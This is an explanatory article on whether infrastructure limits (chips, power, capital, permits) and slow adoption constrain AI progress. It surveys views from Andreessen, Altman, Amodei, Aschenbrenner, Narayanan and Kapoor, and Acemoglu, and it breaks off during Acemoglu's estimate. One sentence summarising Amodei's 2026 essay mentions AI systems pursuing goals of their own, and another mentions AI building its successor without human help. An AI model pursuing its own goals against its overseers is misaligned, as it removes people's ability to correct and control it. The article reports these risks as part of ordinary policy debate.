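# Techno-optimist and critical accounts of AI progress, and the infrastructure limits that test them

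## The dispute and the physical chain behind an AI model

Techno-optimism is the view that technological growth is the main source of human welfare and that societies should speed it up. In the 2020s its adherents have placed many of their hopes in artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Some critics doubt that AI will keep improving at its recent pace. Others think businesses will adopt it slowly however good it gets. A third group accepts the optimists' whole timetable but dislikes the future it leads to.

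Much of the dispute depends on construction. Models need warehouses full of specialized chips, and the chips need as much electricity as a city. The "build-out" is the usual shorthand for the data centers, power supply and chip factories now going up for AI. Data centers are driving up investment by five large technology companies, which put more than $400 billion into long-lived assets in 2025 and were set to spend 75% more in 2026, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. If the build-out stalls, some forecasts about AI won't hold, depending on what they predicted.

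### Three questions

How fast will AI advance? How fast will it change the economy? Will the result be good? People often answer all three at once, as though one settled the others, but any combination is possible:

- A safety researcher can expect AI to surpass every human expert within a few years, expect upheaval in the economy soon after, and dread both.
- An economist can agree about the models and still think that hospitals, courts and factories will need decades to reorganize around them.
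- An investor can believe that models have nearly stopped improving, and that today's versions will make most people richer once firms learn to use them.
- A trade unionist can share the investor's forecast and expect the gains to go to shareholders.

The first two questions can have different answers even within a single forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends and supplies many of the measurements used below, expects in *AI in 2030* that by the end of the decade the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. If so, AI could transform coding well before it changes how many medicines reach pharmacies. Economists use the word diffusion for the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily work, which can lag far behind invention.

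### From capital to paying users

The physical chain behind a model produces compute, the amount of calculation that a developer can use, and it starts with money. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for costing data centers estimates about $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, made up of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. Most of the early money came from hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta that run very large cloud data centers. They could pay out of income, but that is ending. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* overview showed the capital expenditure of five such firms (their spending on long-lived assets) on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies can no longer fund the investment from their balance sheets alone, as the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus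 continues to evolve rapidly* points out, so its pace now depends partly on how willing investors in capital markets are to fund it. Capital is the quickest link in the chain to expand, since a large bond sale takes weeks, but also the quickest to shrink.

Buyers of AI processors depend on chip factories, or fabs, which make the processors from silicon wafers. TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the leading AI chips, needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two to bring it up to full output. Construction of its second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, but volume production is due only in the second half of 2027. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reports an industry comparison in which one very large Taiwanese fab took about 20 months, against 38 months for American fabs from permitting and design to the first wafers. A new generation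 of chip technology takes longer still, five to seven years from development to high volume, as chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC is also converting existing production lines, which is faster.

To run a large model, a processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins processor and memory into one unit. The memory comes from different companies, which have their own fabs and delays. The American memory maker Micron planned to break ground on a New York plant in early 2026 and start production there around 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron outlines grim outlook for DRAM supply in first earnings call*, although the first of its two Idaho fabs should produce chips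 in mid-2027. Wei said in July 2026 that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

The packaged chips go into servers, and the servers into a data center, which supplies power, cooling and fast connections between them. A standard cabinet of 72 Nvidia processors is a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that air cannot carry away that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and carries the heat to equipment outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a full gigawatt. The one-year figure was a projection by Elon Musk's company xAI for its Colossus 2 site, and the typical large project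 takes closer to two years.

A completed data center can't run without electricity. The developer can join the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission and equipment to connect to the grid, or generate power on site, usually by burning natural gas. Many do both in turn. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was planned to start on its own gas generation and draw on the grid as it grew. Grid connections can take years and turbines also have a waiting list, but xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a reason to expect more improvisation like this: energy costs little compared with chips, so an operator who can afford the hardware can probably afford an expensive way to power it.

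Once the chips are running, a developer can train a model by adjusting it against vast amounts of data until it performs well. The final training run of a recent leading model takes around 10^26 calculations, and the experiments and failed attempts beforehand use many times more. Inference, which means running the finished model for users, takes roughly 10^14 calculations per chatbot reply on Ostrovsky's figures, so about a trillion replies use as much computation as one final training run. An estimate in Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* split AI's power use about equally between training, experiments and inference. None of the three has a construction time of its own. A company can move chips from one use to another, but it can expand all three at once only by getting more chips or using them more efficiently.

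Users are the last link in the chain, and their payments justify the next round of investment. This link has grown faster than any of the physical ones. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, and revenue at the fastest-growing AI developer rose about tenfold a year over the same period. Growth has to continue for revenue to keep justifying new investment. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot keep rising at its present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has by then become a transformative commercial success.

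The stages overlap in time, so their delays do not simply add up. The pace at any moment depends on the binding constraint, the input whose shortage holds back everything else. An extra power plant yields no extra AI while packaging is short, and chips sit unused when there isn't enough power to run them. Wei told analysts that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centers, down to the buildings and racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

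A fab that TSMC starts today will serve demand three to five years away, so the company must plan for sales that its customers have not yet made. Wei says each customer gives an honest and ambitious forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth", presumably because they cannot all win the same market. TSMC therefore builds to its own estimate of demand. If that estimate is too low, there will be a shortage that no amount of money can fix quickly.

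### Power, energy and the size of a data center

Power is the rate at which energy is used or produced. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a steady 1 GW over the 8,760 hours in a year comes to 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours. The city of Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, an average of 1,027 MW, or about 1 GW.

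Data centers typically draw an average of 60% to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database. At 70%, a 1 GW site would use about 6.1 terawatt-hours a year, well below the 8.76 terawatt-hours calculated from its advertised size.

The distinction also helps explain why people disagree about whether the industry strains the electricity system. Data centers of all kinds consume around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). That figure measures energy, averaged over the globe and the year. But a local utility has to supply enough power for its own area at the hour of highest summer demand, and data centers are concentrated in certain areas.

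Power figures also depend on what counts as part of the data center. IT power covers only the AI chips, the rest of each server, and the switches between servers. Facility power covers the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *GPUs account for about 40% of power usage in AI data centers* starts with the power drawn by the chips (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common kind of AI chip). It multiplies this by 1.53 to include the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment, and by 1.4 for cooling and losses. The product is 2.44, so a site with 1 GW of facility power has only about 410 MW going into the chips. The factor for cooling and losses varies by site, and Epoch assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers, which tend to run more efficient buildings, and 1.4 for everyone else.

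Published sizes for the same site can therefore differ by a factor of two without any of them being wrong. Amazon operates a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the campus's IT power at 1,037 MW in early November, or about 1,240 MW of facility power at the hyperscaler ratio. The planned size is 1,925 MW of IT power, or about 2,310 MW for the whole facility. Any of these four figures could appear in a headline. They are also estimates, based mostly on permits and satellite images of cooling equipment, and Epoch expects about one in five of its IT power figures to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

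Power is also an imprecise measure of compute. Sites are commonly compared in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak calculating speed. Colossus 2, with about 1,246 MW of IT power in Epoch's database, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. New Carlisle has 83% as much power but only 55% as much compute, because it runs different chips. Better algorithms also get the same result from fewer calculations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so three times the chips and twice the efficiency make six times the effective compute.

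### Three kinds of limit

People who say that infrastructure will "stop" AI may mean any of three things. The strictest is a ceiling that no amount of money or time can remove. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examines one candidate, the "latency wall". Each training step can begin only after the previous one finishes, and signals take time to travel within and between chips. Beyond some size, a developer can no longer complete a larger training run in the same number of months by adding chips.

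Hard limits are rare, and developers can work around some apparent ones. The largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 GW, while a leading training run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. Ostrovsky expects developers to get around this apparent limit on the size of a single site by linking several data centers with fiber-optic cable and training across all of them, at added engineering expense.

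Most of the limits along the chain are of the second kind and restrict the rate of growth. More factories, transformers and transmission lines can be built, but not quickly. A chart in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows the main limits (gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging) on a scale of years. The agency kept its central projection for data center demand to 2030 close to its 2025 projection, despite the surge in spending, because these bottlenecks limit near-term growth. It sees more room for growth later.

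The third kind is a cost that someone must agree to bear. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, gives an example. Utilities in some regions pay power plants in advance to be available. The payment depends on forecast demand, so household bills can rise before anyone has built a data center, which gives those households a reason to object. In other regions, utilities pay only for electricity delivered, and similar growth doesn't cause such a jump. A speaker in *14 Ways of Looking at AI* says the industry may be asking Americans to put a trillion dollars or more into the grid for a technology that many of them expect to take their jobs. Lenders and shareholders also belong in this category, because they bear a cost in the hope of a return and can change their minds.

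A forecast can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled about every 13 months, reaching 300 MW in March 2025. If the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power. They judged that the chips and the money could likely be found and that power would be the main obstacle. No known limit rules the system out, particularly if its owner can spread it over several sites. But if suppliers could double the power only every 18 months, the 9 GW system would arrive in mid-2032, two years later than forecast. If investors refused to spend the $200 billion, or local residents opposed the turbines, the system might never be built, even if every factory could deliver its parts.

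Forecasts of what AI will be able to do depend on infrastructure less directly. Better algorithms can make up for missing compute, so a developer may reach a given capability on time even if its data center opens two years late. Extra compute can also bring less improvement than expected, so a developer may miss its target even with every chip it ordered.

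## The optimists' case for rapid transformation

Optimists about AI know that chips, power stations and permits take time, but they expect people to overcome these delays. The best-known statements of their case come from four men in the industry. Marc Andreessen helped create an early web browser and now runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, and Dario Amodei heads Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner used to work at OpenAI and now manages an investment fund that bets on the AI build-out. All four have a financial stake in the technology, which doesn't make them wrong but is a good reason to check their premises.

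### Growth, intelligence and energy

Andreessen bases his case on welfare, writing in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "everything good is downstream of growth". Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resource use has limits, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. Better technology makes goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and new industries emerge to supply them. He trusts free markets to direct this process, and VentureBeat read the essay as a defense of capitalism as much as of technology.

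Andreessen considers intelligence and energy the two most important inputs and wants both to become abundant. Each would help produce the other, because smarter machines can find better ways to generate energy and cheap energy can run more machines. He proposes raising everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then increasing it a thousandfold. He also writes that the world's population could "quite easily expand to 50 billion people or more", a line Jones (2023) quoted in *Fortune*. Andreessen attaches no dates to any of this. He is arguing about what people should want, so a ten-year delay in building data centers would not refute him.

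Andreessen's account of who benefits relies on the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value of their inventions. The rest goes to everyone else, mostly through lower prices. But Nordhaus's figure is an average across the American economy in the second half of the twentieth century. AI may follow the pattern while several developers compete for the same customers, though a developer with no close rival could keep much more.

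Altman (2025) names the same two inputs and says the change has already begun. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", he wrote that June in *The Gentle Singularity*. The singularity is the point at which AI outgrows human understanding and control of events. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in 2005. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans with computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Altman writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit" (quoted in TechRadar), and he considers it gentle because people adjust as they go and each step looks ordinary by the time it arrives.

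He expects several feedback loops to drive the process. AI helps researchers build better AI, and its revenue pays for more data centers. Eventually robots could mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chips and data centers. That would shorten many of the construction delays along the physical chain, but existing factories would still have to build the first generation of robots at their current pace.

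Altman also predicts that the cost of intelligence will fall until it is close to the cost of the electricity used to run it. Ostrovsky found that energy is now a small part of the cost of running AI, so chips and buildings would have to become extremely cheap for this to happen.

### A gigawatt a week

In September 2025, Altman's essay "Abundant Intelligence" proposed building "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week" (quoted in the Chat GPT Is Eating the World blog post *Sam Altman*, 2025). He suggests that with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI might find a cure for cancer or give every student on earth a personal tutor, and that with too little compute, society would have to choose between them.

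A gigawatt a week is 52 gigawatts a year. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $2 trillion a year, nearly three times what the five large technology companies were set to invest in 2026. If the sites ran at 70% of capacity, each year's additions would use 319 terawatt-hours annually, about 35 times as much electricity as Seattle uses. A year's output from Altman's factory could take up all the new generating capacity that the United States connected in a recent year, which Anthropic put at several dozen gigawatts in a set of policy proposals.

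He wrote that the job would be "extremely difficult", take years, and need innovation in chips, power, construction and robotics, according to lines reproduced in the newsletter Natural20. He set no deadline. OpenAI's more concrete commitment at the time was a deal with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts, equal to at least ten weeks of building at a gigawatt a week. The first of that capacity was due to start up at the end of 2026.

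Altman's cancer example assumes without argument that a shortage of computation is delaying a cure. Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, thinks much of the delay has other causes.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei asks what would happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once. He sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

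He rejects the idea that such a system would remake the world within days, because even geniuses have to build hardware and wait for experiments. "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust", he writes. He also rejects the idea that real-world obstacles would leave the system with almost nothing to add, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve faster.

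To find the middle ground he borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force with plenty of planes gains from hiring pilots, but once every plane has a pilot, another one adds nothing. Amodei suggests treating intelligence the same way and asking what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful. He lists five things:

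- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and chemical reactions finish at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A cleverer theorist would be less use than a bigger accelerator.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic or tangled that a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
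- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and an AI that shares human values would not break laws or harm people to get its way.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, however intelligent its designer.

An online simulator, *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, lets visitors multiply an AI's intelligence by up to 100 and see which of the five becomes the bottleneck in a given field. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with six spent thinking and four waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster cuts the six years to about three weeks, but the project still takes just over four years. Making the AI another thousand times faster would save at most those three weeks. From then on, more intelligence helps only if it shortens the waiting or lets more projects run at once.

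Amodei expects other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve in the short run, but he expects people and AI systems to use it to work around them over time. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or design better clinical trials. The limits may never disappear completely, and he regards some of them, such as physical laws, as absolute.

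Biology is his main example. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and everything else in medicine would largely follow. Ten times the rate for five to ten years gives 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". His list of possible results includes preventing or curing most diseases and doubling the human lifespan.

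Amodei argues that a shortage of intelligence holds biology back. He points out that a tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. And successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts, so money was not the main shortage.

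Repeated successes by the same scientists suggest that talent is the scarce ingredient, but they don't prove it, because a first success also brings equipment, staff and attention. Amodei also blames some delays on a scientific community that wouldn't support promising ideas. A brilliant AI might meet the same resistance, which belongs under human constraints on his own list.

His theory also implies a limit on how fast progress can happen. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one year. Many projects can run in parallel, but each needs a minimum number of experiments, and each experiment takes a minimum amount of time.

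Clinical trials look like the most obvious objection, and Amodei answers part of it well. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a huge number of patients to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. They can detect a large effect sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

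But vaccines are unusually quick to test during a pandemic. A vaccine trial can finish once enough volunteers have caught the disease, and in 2020 that didn't take long. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's may have to follow healthy people for years, however good the drug is. Amodei acknowledges this difficulty for anti-aging drugs and hopes that better laboratory models will reduce the need for repeated trials.

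Readers have criticized Amodei's estimate as both too fast and too slow. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agreed with much of the essay but expected slower progress because he considered institutions and laws "more binding than Dario does". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #86*, thought a rich and eager society could get around many of the restrictions and progress faster. He also doubted that AI would stay at the level of a country of geniuses for five years while the rest of the world carried on as normal. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, where he says that AI probably will build better AI, but that the other limits will blunt the effect on science. They disagree about how many of the limits enough intelligence could overcome, and nobody can settle that by looking at today's systems.

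He is less sure about the economy than about medicine. Average income is around $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and closing that gap means dealing with corruption, weak institutions and people who distrust new treatments. He hopes for unprecedented growth in poor countries but isn't confident it will happen.

The essay leaves out most of the infrastructure build-out because its timeline begins once powerful AI exists. Amodei assumes that the chips used to train the model can then run millions of copies of it, and that data centers will be large enough for this by about 2027. A shortage of power or chips could therefore delay powerful AI or reduce the number of copies. It would matter less to research already limited by slow experiments, such as those that have to wait for mice to age.

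### What Amodei added in 2026

Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), appeared in January and runs to about 20,000 words. It is mostly about what could go wrong: AI systems that pursue goals of their own, individuals who use AI to make biological or cyber weapons, and governments that use it for total control. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the proposed remedies, which include controls on exports of advanced chips and legal limits on surveillance, more interesting than the warnings.

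Amodei had also grown more confident about speed. He sees a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's ability beneath public opinion's swings between hype and claims that AI has hit a wall. Lockwood reproduces that phrase in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, along with a forecast that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. The forecast is consistent with the 2024 theory of limits because AI can design its successor in software, where experiments run quickly if chips are available, while clinical trials still take as long as before.

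He also worries more than Andreessen about how the gains are distributed. In a passage that the blogger cyanbane quotes, he says the people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". Andreessen expects markets to spread most of the benefits without such generosity.

### Why optimists expect the infrastructure to follow

These writers are confident in the build-out for economic reasons, though none thinks it will be easy. They argue that AI is so valuable that its developers can outbid other buyers for whatever is scarce, that high prices persuade suppliers to produce more, and that any remaining barriers are choices that governments can reverse.

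The first step is strong for electricity. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a 1-gigawatt data center running at 70% of capacity would cost around $370 million a year. Tripling the price would add about $740 million a year, or 2% of the $38 billion that the site cost to build. Few factories could survive if their electricity bills tripled, but an AI developer with paying customers might barely notice the increase.

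OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes how growth in AI use could sustain itself. As AI gets cheaper, more tasks become worth giving to it, and wider use brings in revenue and shows the company how much demand to expect. That information is useful because suppliers such as TSMC have to guess at demand years ahead. It remains uncertain whether the revenue will be large enough.

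For the second step, OpenAI (2025) argues that in free societies "infrastructure gets built because people want or need it". Shortages have attracted money. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner (2024) described a "fierce scramble" for every power contract and transformer that companies could find. But high prices increased orders for gas turbines faster than they increased supply. Two years later, buyers were waiting up to six years for the largest turbines, and manufacturers had sold their output through 2027, according to Dubach in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

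Until suppliers expand, a higher bid only changes who gets the existing turbines. That may be enough for AI, because if data centers outbid other customers, the build-out can continue through a shortage while the others wait or pay more. The optimists would then be right about speed, but the other customers would have a grievance.

### Barriers that people made

Aschenbrenner made the third step famous. In *Situational Awareness*, his book-length essay of 2024, he argued that electricity would limit AI more than money would, but that the United States could power the largest data centers he foresaw. He called the American barriers "entirely self-made". Third-party notes on the essay list environmental review, permits and utility regulation among these barriers, and describe natural gas as the obvious near-term fuel. He also blamed the large cloud companies' climate pledges.

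China is the best evidence for his view. According to Anthropic, it connected more than 400 gigawatts of new power in the same year that the United States connected several dozen. Physical limits don't explain a gap that wide, so the United States could presumably build much faster than it does.

Much of the delay in building data centers comes from procedure, and Anthropic proposed practical ways to start reducing it. Developers could lease federal land, where state and local zoning would not apply. The government could review the environmental effects of data centers as a class instead of one by one, and could require utilities to connect projects that matter for national security.

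These barriers are often "self-made" in the sense that nature doesn't impose them, but people can't necessarily remove them quickly. Many rules protect people who wanted them, such as neighbors who object to noise or customers who fear higher bills, and those people will usually fight to keep them. Even a country of geniuses would have to wait for legislatures, which may need years to change a law, and opponents can then challenge the change in court. Amodei's list of limits includes laws and the behavior of governments for this reason.

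Some shortages don't fit the argument that they are self-made. An official who decides to grant a permit can do so in an afternoon, but a turbine factory takes years to build under any government. Calling the lack of factories self-made, because manufacturers chose not to build them earlier, would stretch the term to cover almost every limit except the laws of physics. It would then be little help in estimating how long anything will take.

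Aschenbrenner's own record suggests which barriers fall first. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Dubach judged in May 2026 that eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true and that eight about political economy had failed. This is one analyst's scoring of predictions he selected himself. Still, the pattern makes sense. The successes included the use of natural gas for AI despite those climate pledges, which a company can drop as soon as its executives agree. Elections, coalitions, and reform of permits and utility regulation depend on many people who want different things.

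### Risk and regulation

The four optimists disagree most about danger. Andreessen's manifesto lists among its enemies "trust and safety", technology companies' term for their work against abuse of their products. He holds that if AI is slowed, people will die of diseases it could have cured. He was still criticising the AI safety movement in October 2024, after two writers who disagreed about most AI policy jointly proposed that leading developers disclose new capabilities, publish their safety plans and protect whistleblowers. Andreessen responded that most of the movement wanted to hand the technology to a few unaccountable companies. Mowshowitz recorded the exchange with some exasperation, since the proposal would have made those companies more accountable.

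Amodei shares Andreessen's hopes for medicine but says he focuses on risks because they are all that stands in the way of a good future. He doesn't expect AI to favor democracy or peace by itself. In 2024 he proposed that democracies secure the supply of advanced chips, keep those chips from rivals, and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that side with them. Aschenbrenner likewise treats AI as a contest between states, and he wants far tighter security at the laboratories to keep rivals from stealing the models.

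Altman is harder to classify. He presents the transition as manageable, and in July 2026, according to Fortune, he told an interviewer that for the first time in over a decade he had begun to think about what comes after superintelligence. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz accused him of trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when it won't be without a great deal of work.

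These disputes suggest that not all optimists want minimal regulation. Anthropic asks for lighter rules on building data centers, while its chief executive asks for stricter rules on what models may do and who may buy the chips. A government could grant either request without the other. Andreessen would welcome faster construction but oppose most of the stricter rules.

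## The case that adoption will be slow, and the evidence on adoption

Even if every data center opens on time and AI models keep improving, hospitals and law firms still have to work out how to use the models. Some researchers expect that to take decades. The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

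"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, so a normal technology can change almost everything people do. The paper rejects the idea of AI as something like a separate species that will decide its own future. Its median expectation is gradual change over decades, and it gives no probabilities.

### From a model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from laboratory to economy into stages that move at different speeds. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates them with legal research. Creating a new language model is invention. Building an application on top of it, such as a research tool for lawyers, is innovation. Persuading most law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into early adoption, when individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, when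 organizations, laws and customs change around it.

A different factor limits the speed of each stage. Narayanan's slides, which share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, give the limit on invention as "herding", in which researchers crowd into whichever method looks most promising and neglect the rest. For applications, the limit is the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. Suppose a model drafts a sound contract nine times out of ten. A lawyer who can't tell which draft is bad still has to check all ten.

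Early adoption is slow because people take time to learn and mistakes in some fields are dangerous. The essay's example is software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. Prospect magazine pairs this with another of the essay's examples, the rare road situations that delayed self-driving cars.

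Adaptation can take longest, since it often needs many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. Narayanan told the publisher O'Reilly that people focus too much on AI developers and too little on "all the other companies who are going to be deploying AI".

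The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. As *Lab vs. Life* explains, the essay treats progress as a loop between research and real-world use. Narayanan thinks models have learned most of what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires customers to trust them with real work. This part of the argument has held up less well than the rest, because models have improved rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and developers can generate practice on those tasks without waiting for customers.

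The stages also explain why Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, this "tells us remarkably little about AI's ability to practice law". The exam rewards legal knowledge, where language models are strongest, and mostly omits the practical skills that are hard to test in a standard format.

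Benchmarks measure only invention. In his slides, Narayanan suggests measuring applications with uplift studies, which compare people who have a product with people who don't. He suggests surveys for early adoption and economic statistics for adaptation. A model's benchmark score could therefore rise from 50% to 90% in a year without any change in the other measures.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor clarified later

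Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor thought these new readers had misunderstood it. They expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument. Only evidence about how people use AI can test it.

They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A developer can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day.

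That last figure can support either side. Use of the thinking models jumped when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Habit had kept people from using a better tool for a year, as the slow-adoption view predicts, but one product change removed much of that obstacle.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, receives little attention in the original essay. The 2025 guide explains that this is because the obstacles to using AI lie outside the system, so a better design can't remove them. According to a footnote, however, the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

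By November 2026 the two had changed their position somewhat. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization called STABL that will test claims about self-improvement directly. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organizations will set the pace of social change. They also criticize those who treat every existing institution as fixed. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want to find ways to run trials faster. They link to Amodei's compressed century as an example of ignoring such obstacles, which is a little unfair because his own list of limits includes laws and habits.

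### Electric motors and factory floors

The favorite precedent for slow adoption comes from "The Dynamo and the Computer", a paper by the Stanford economist Paul David. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with one big motor, kept the shafts and belts, and gained little.

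The large gains came from putting a small motor on every machine. *On the Dynamo and Email* recounts that this change, which looks obvious in hindsight, took decades to spread. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shaft, and run only those they needed, but they had to redesign buildings and retrain workers to do so. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* dates the first power stations to the early 1880s. In 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

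Other technologies followed a similar course. The IMF (2025) describes how steam power required workers to move into factories and computers required firms to reorganize their administration. It also notes that the first industries to use steam were a small part of the economy, so even large gains there added little to total output.

A company that gives every employee a chatbot but keeps its old procedures is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept its old layout. Drafting a motion in an hour instead of a day barely shortens a client's wait if the court takes nine months to hear it. Some gains may also cancel out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect lawyers on both sides of a case to use the time they save to outdo each other.

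The factory precedent helps explain why adoption might be delayed, but it is less useful for predicting how long the delay will last. Factory owners hesitated partly because they didn't want to scrap sound buildings and working engines. Most offices have nothing comparable to scrap, although existing contracts, job descriptions and managers who prefer current practices may still slow adoption.

### Acemoglu's estimate

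Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, put a number on similar doubts in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. His formula is short:

Productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He calculated each term from two others. For the share of tasks affected, he started from an estimate that about 20% of tasks are "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do them or greatly speed them up. He then used another study's estimate that only 23% of those tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy.

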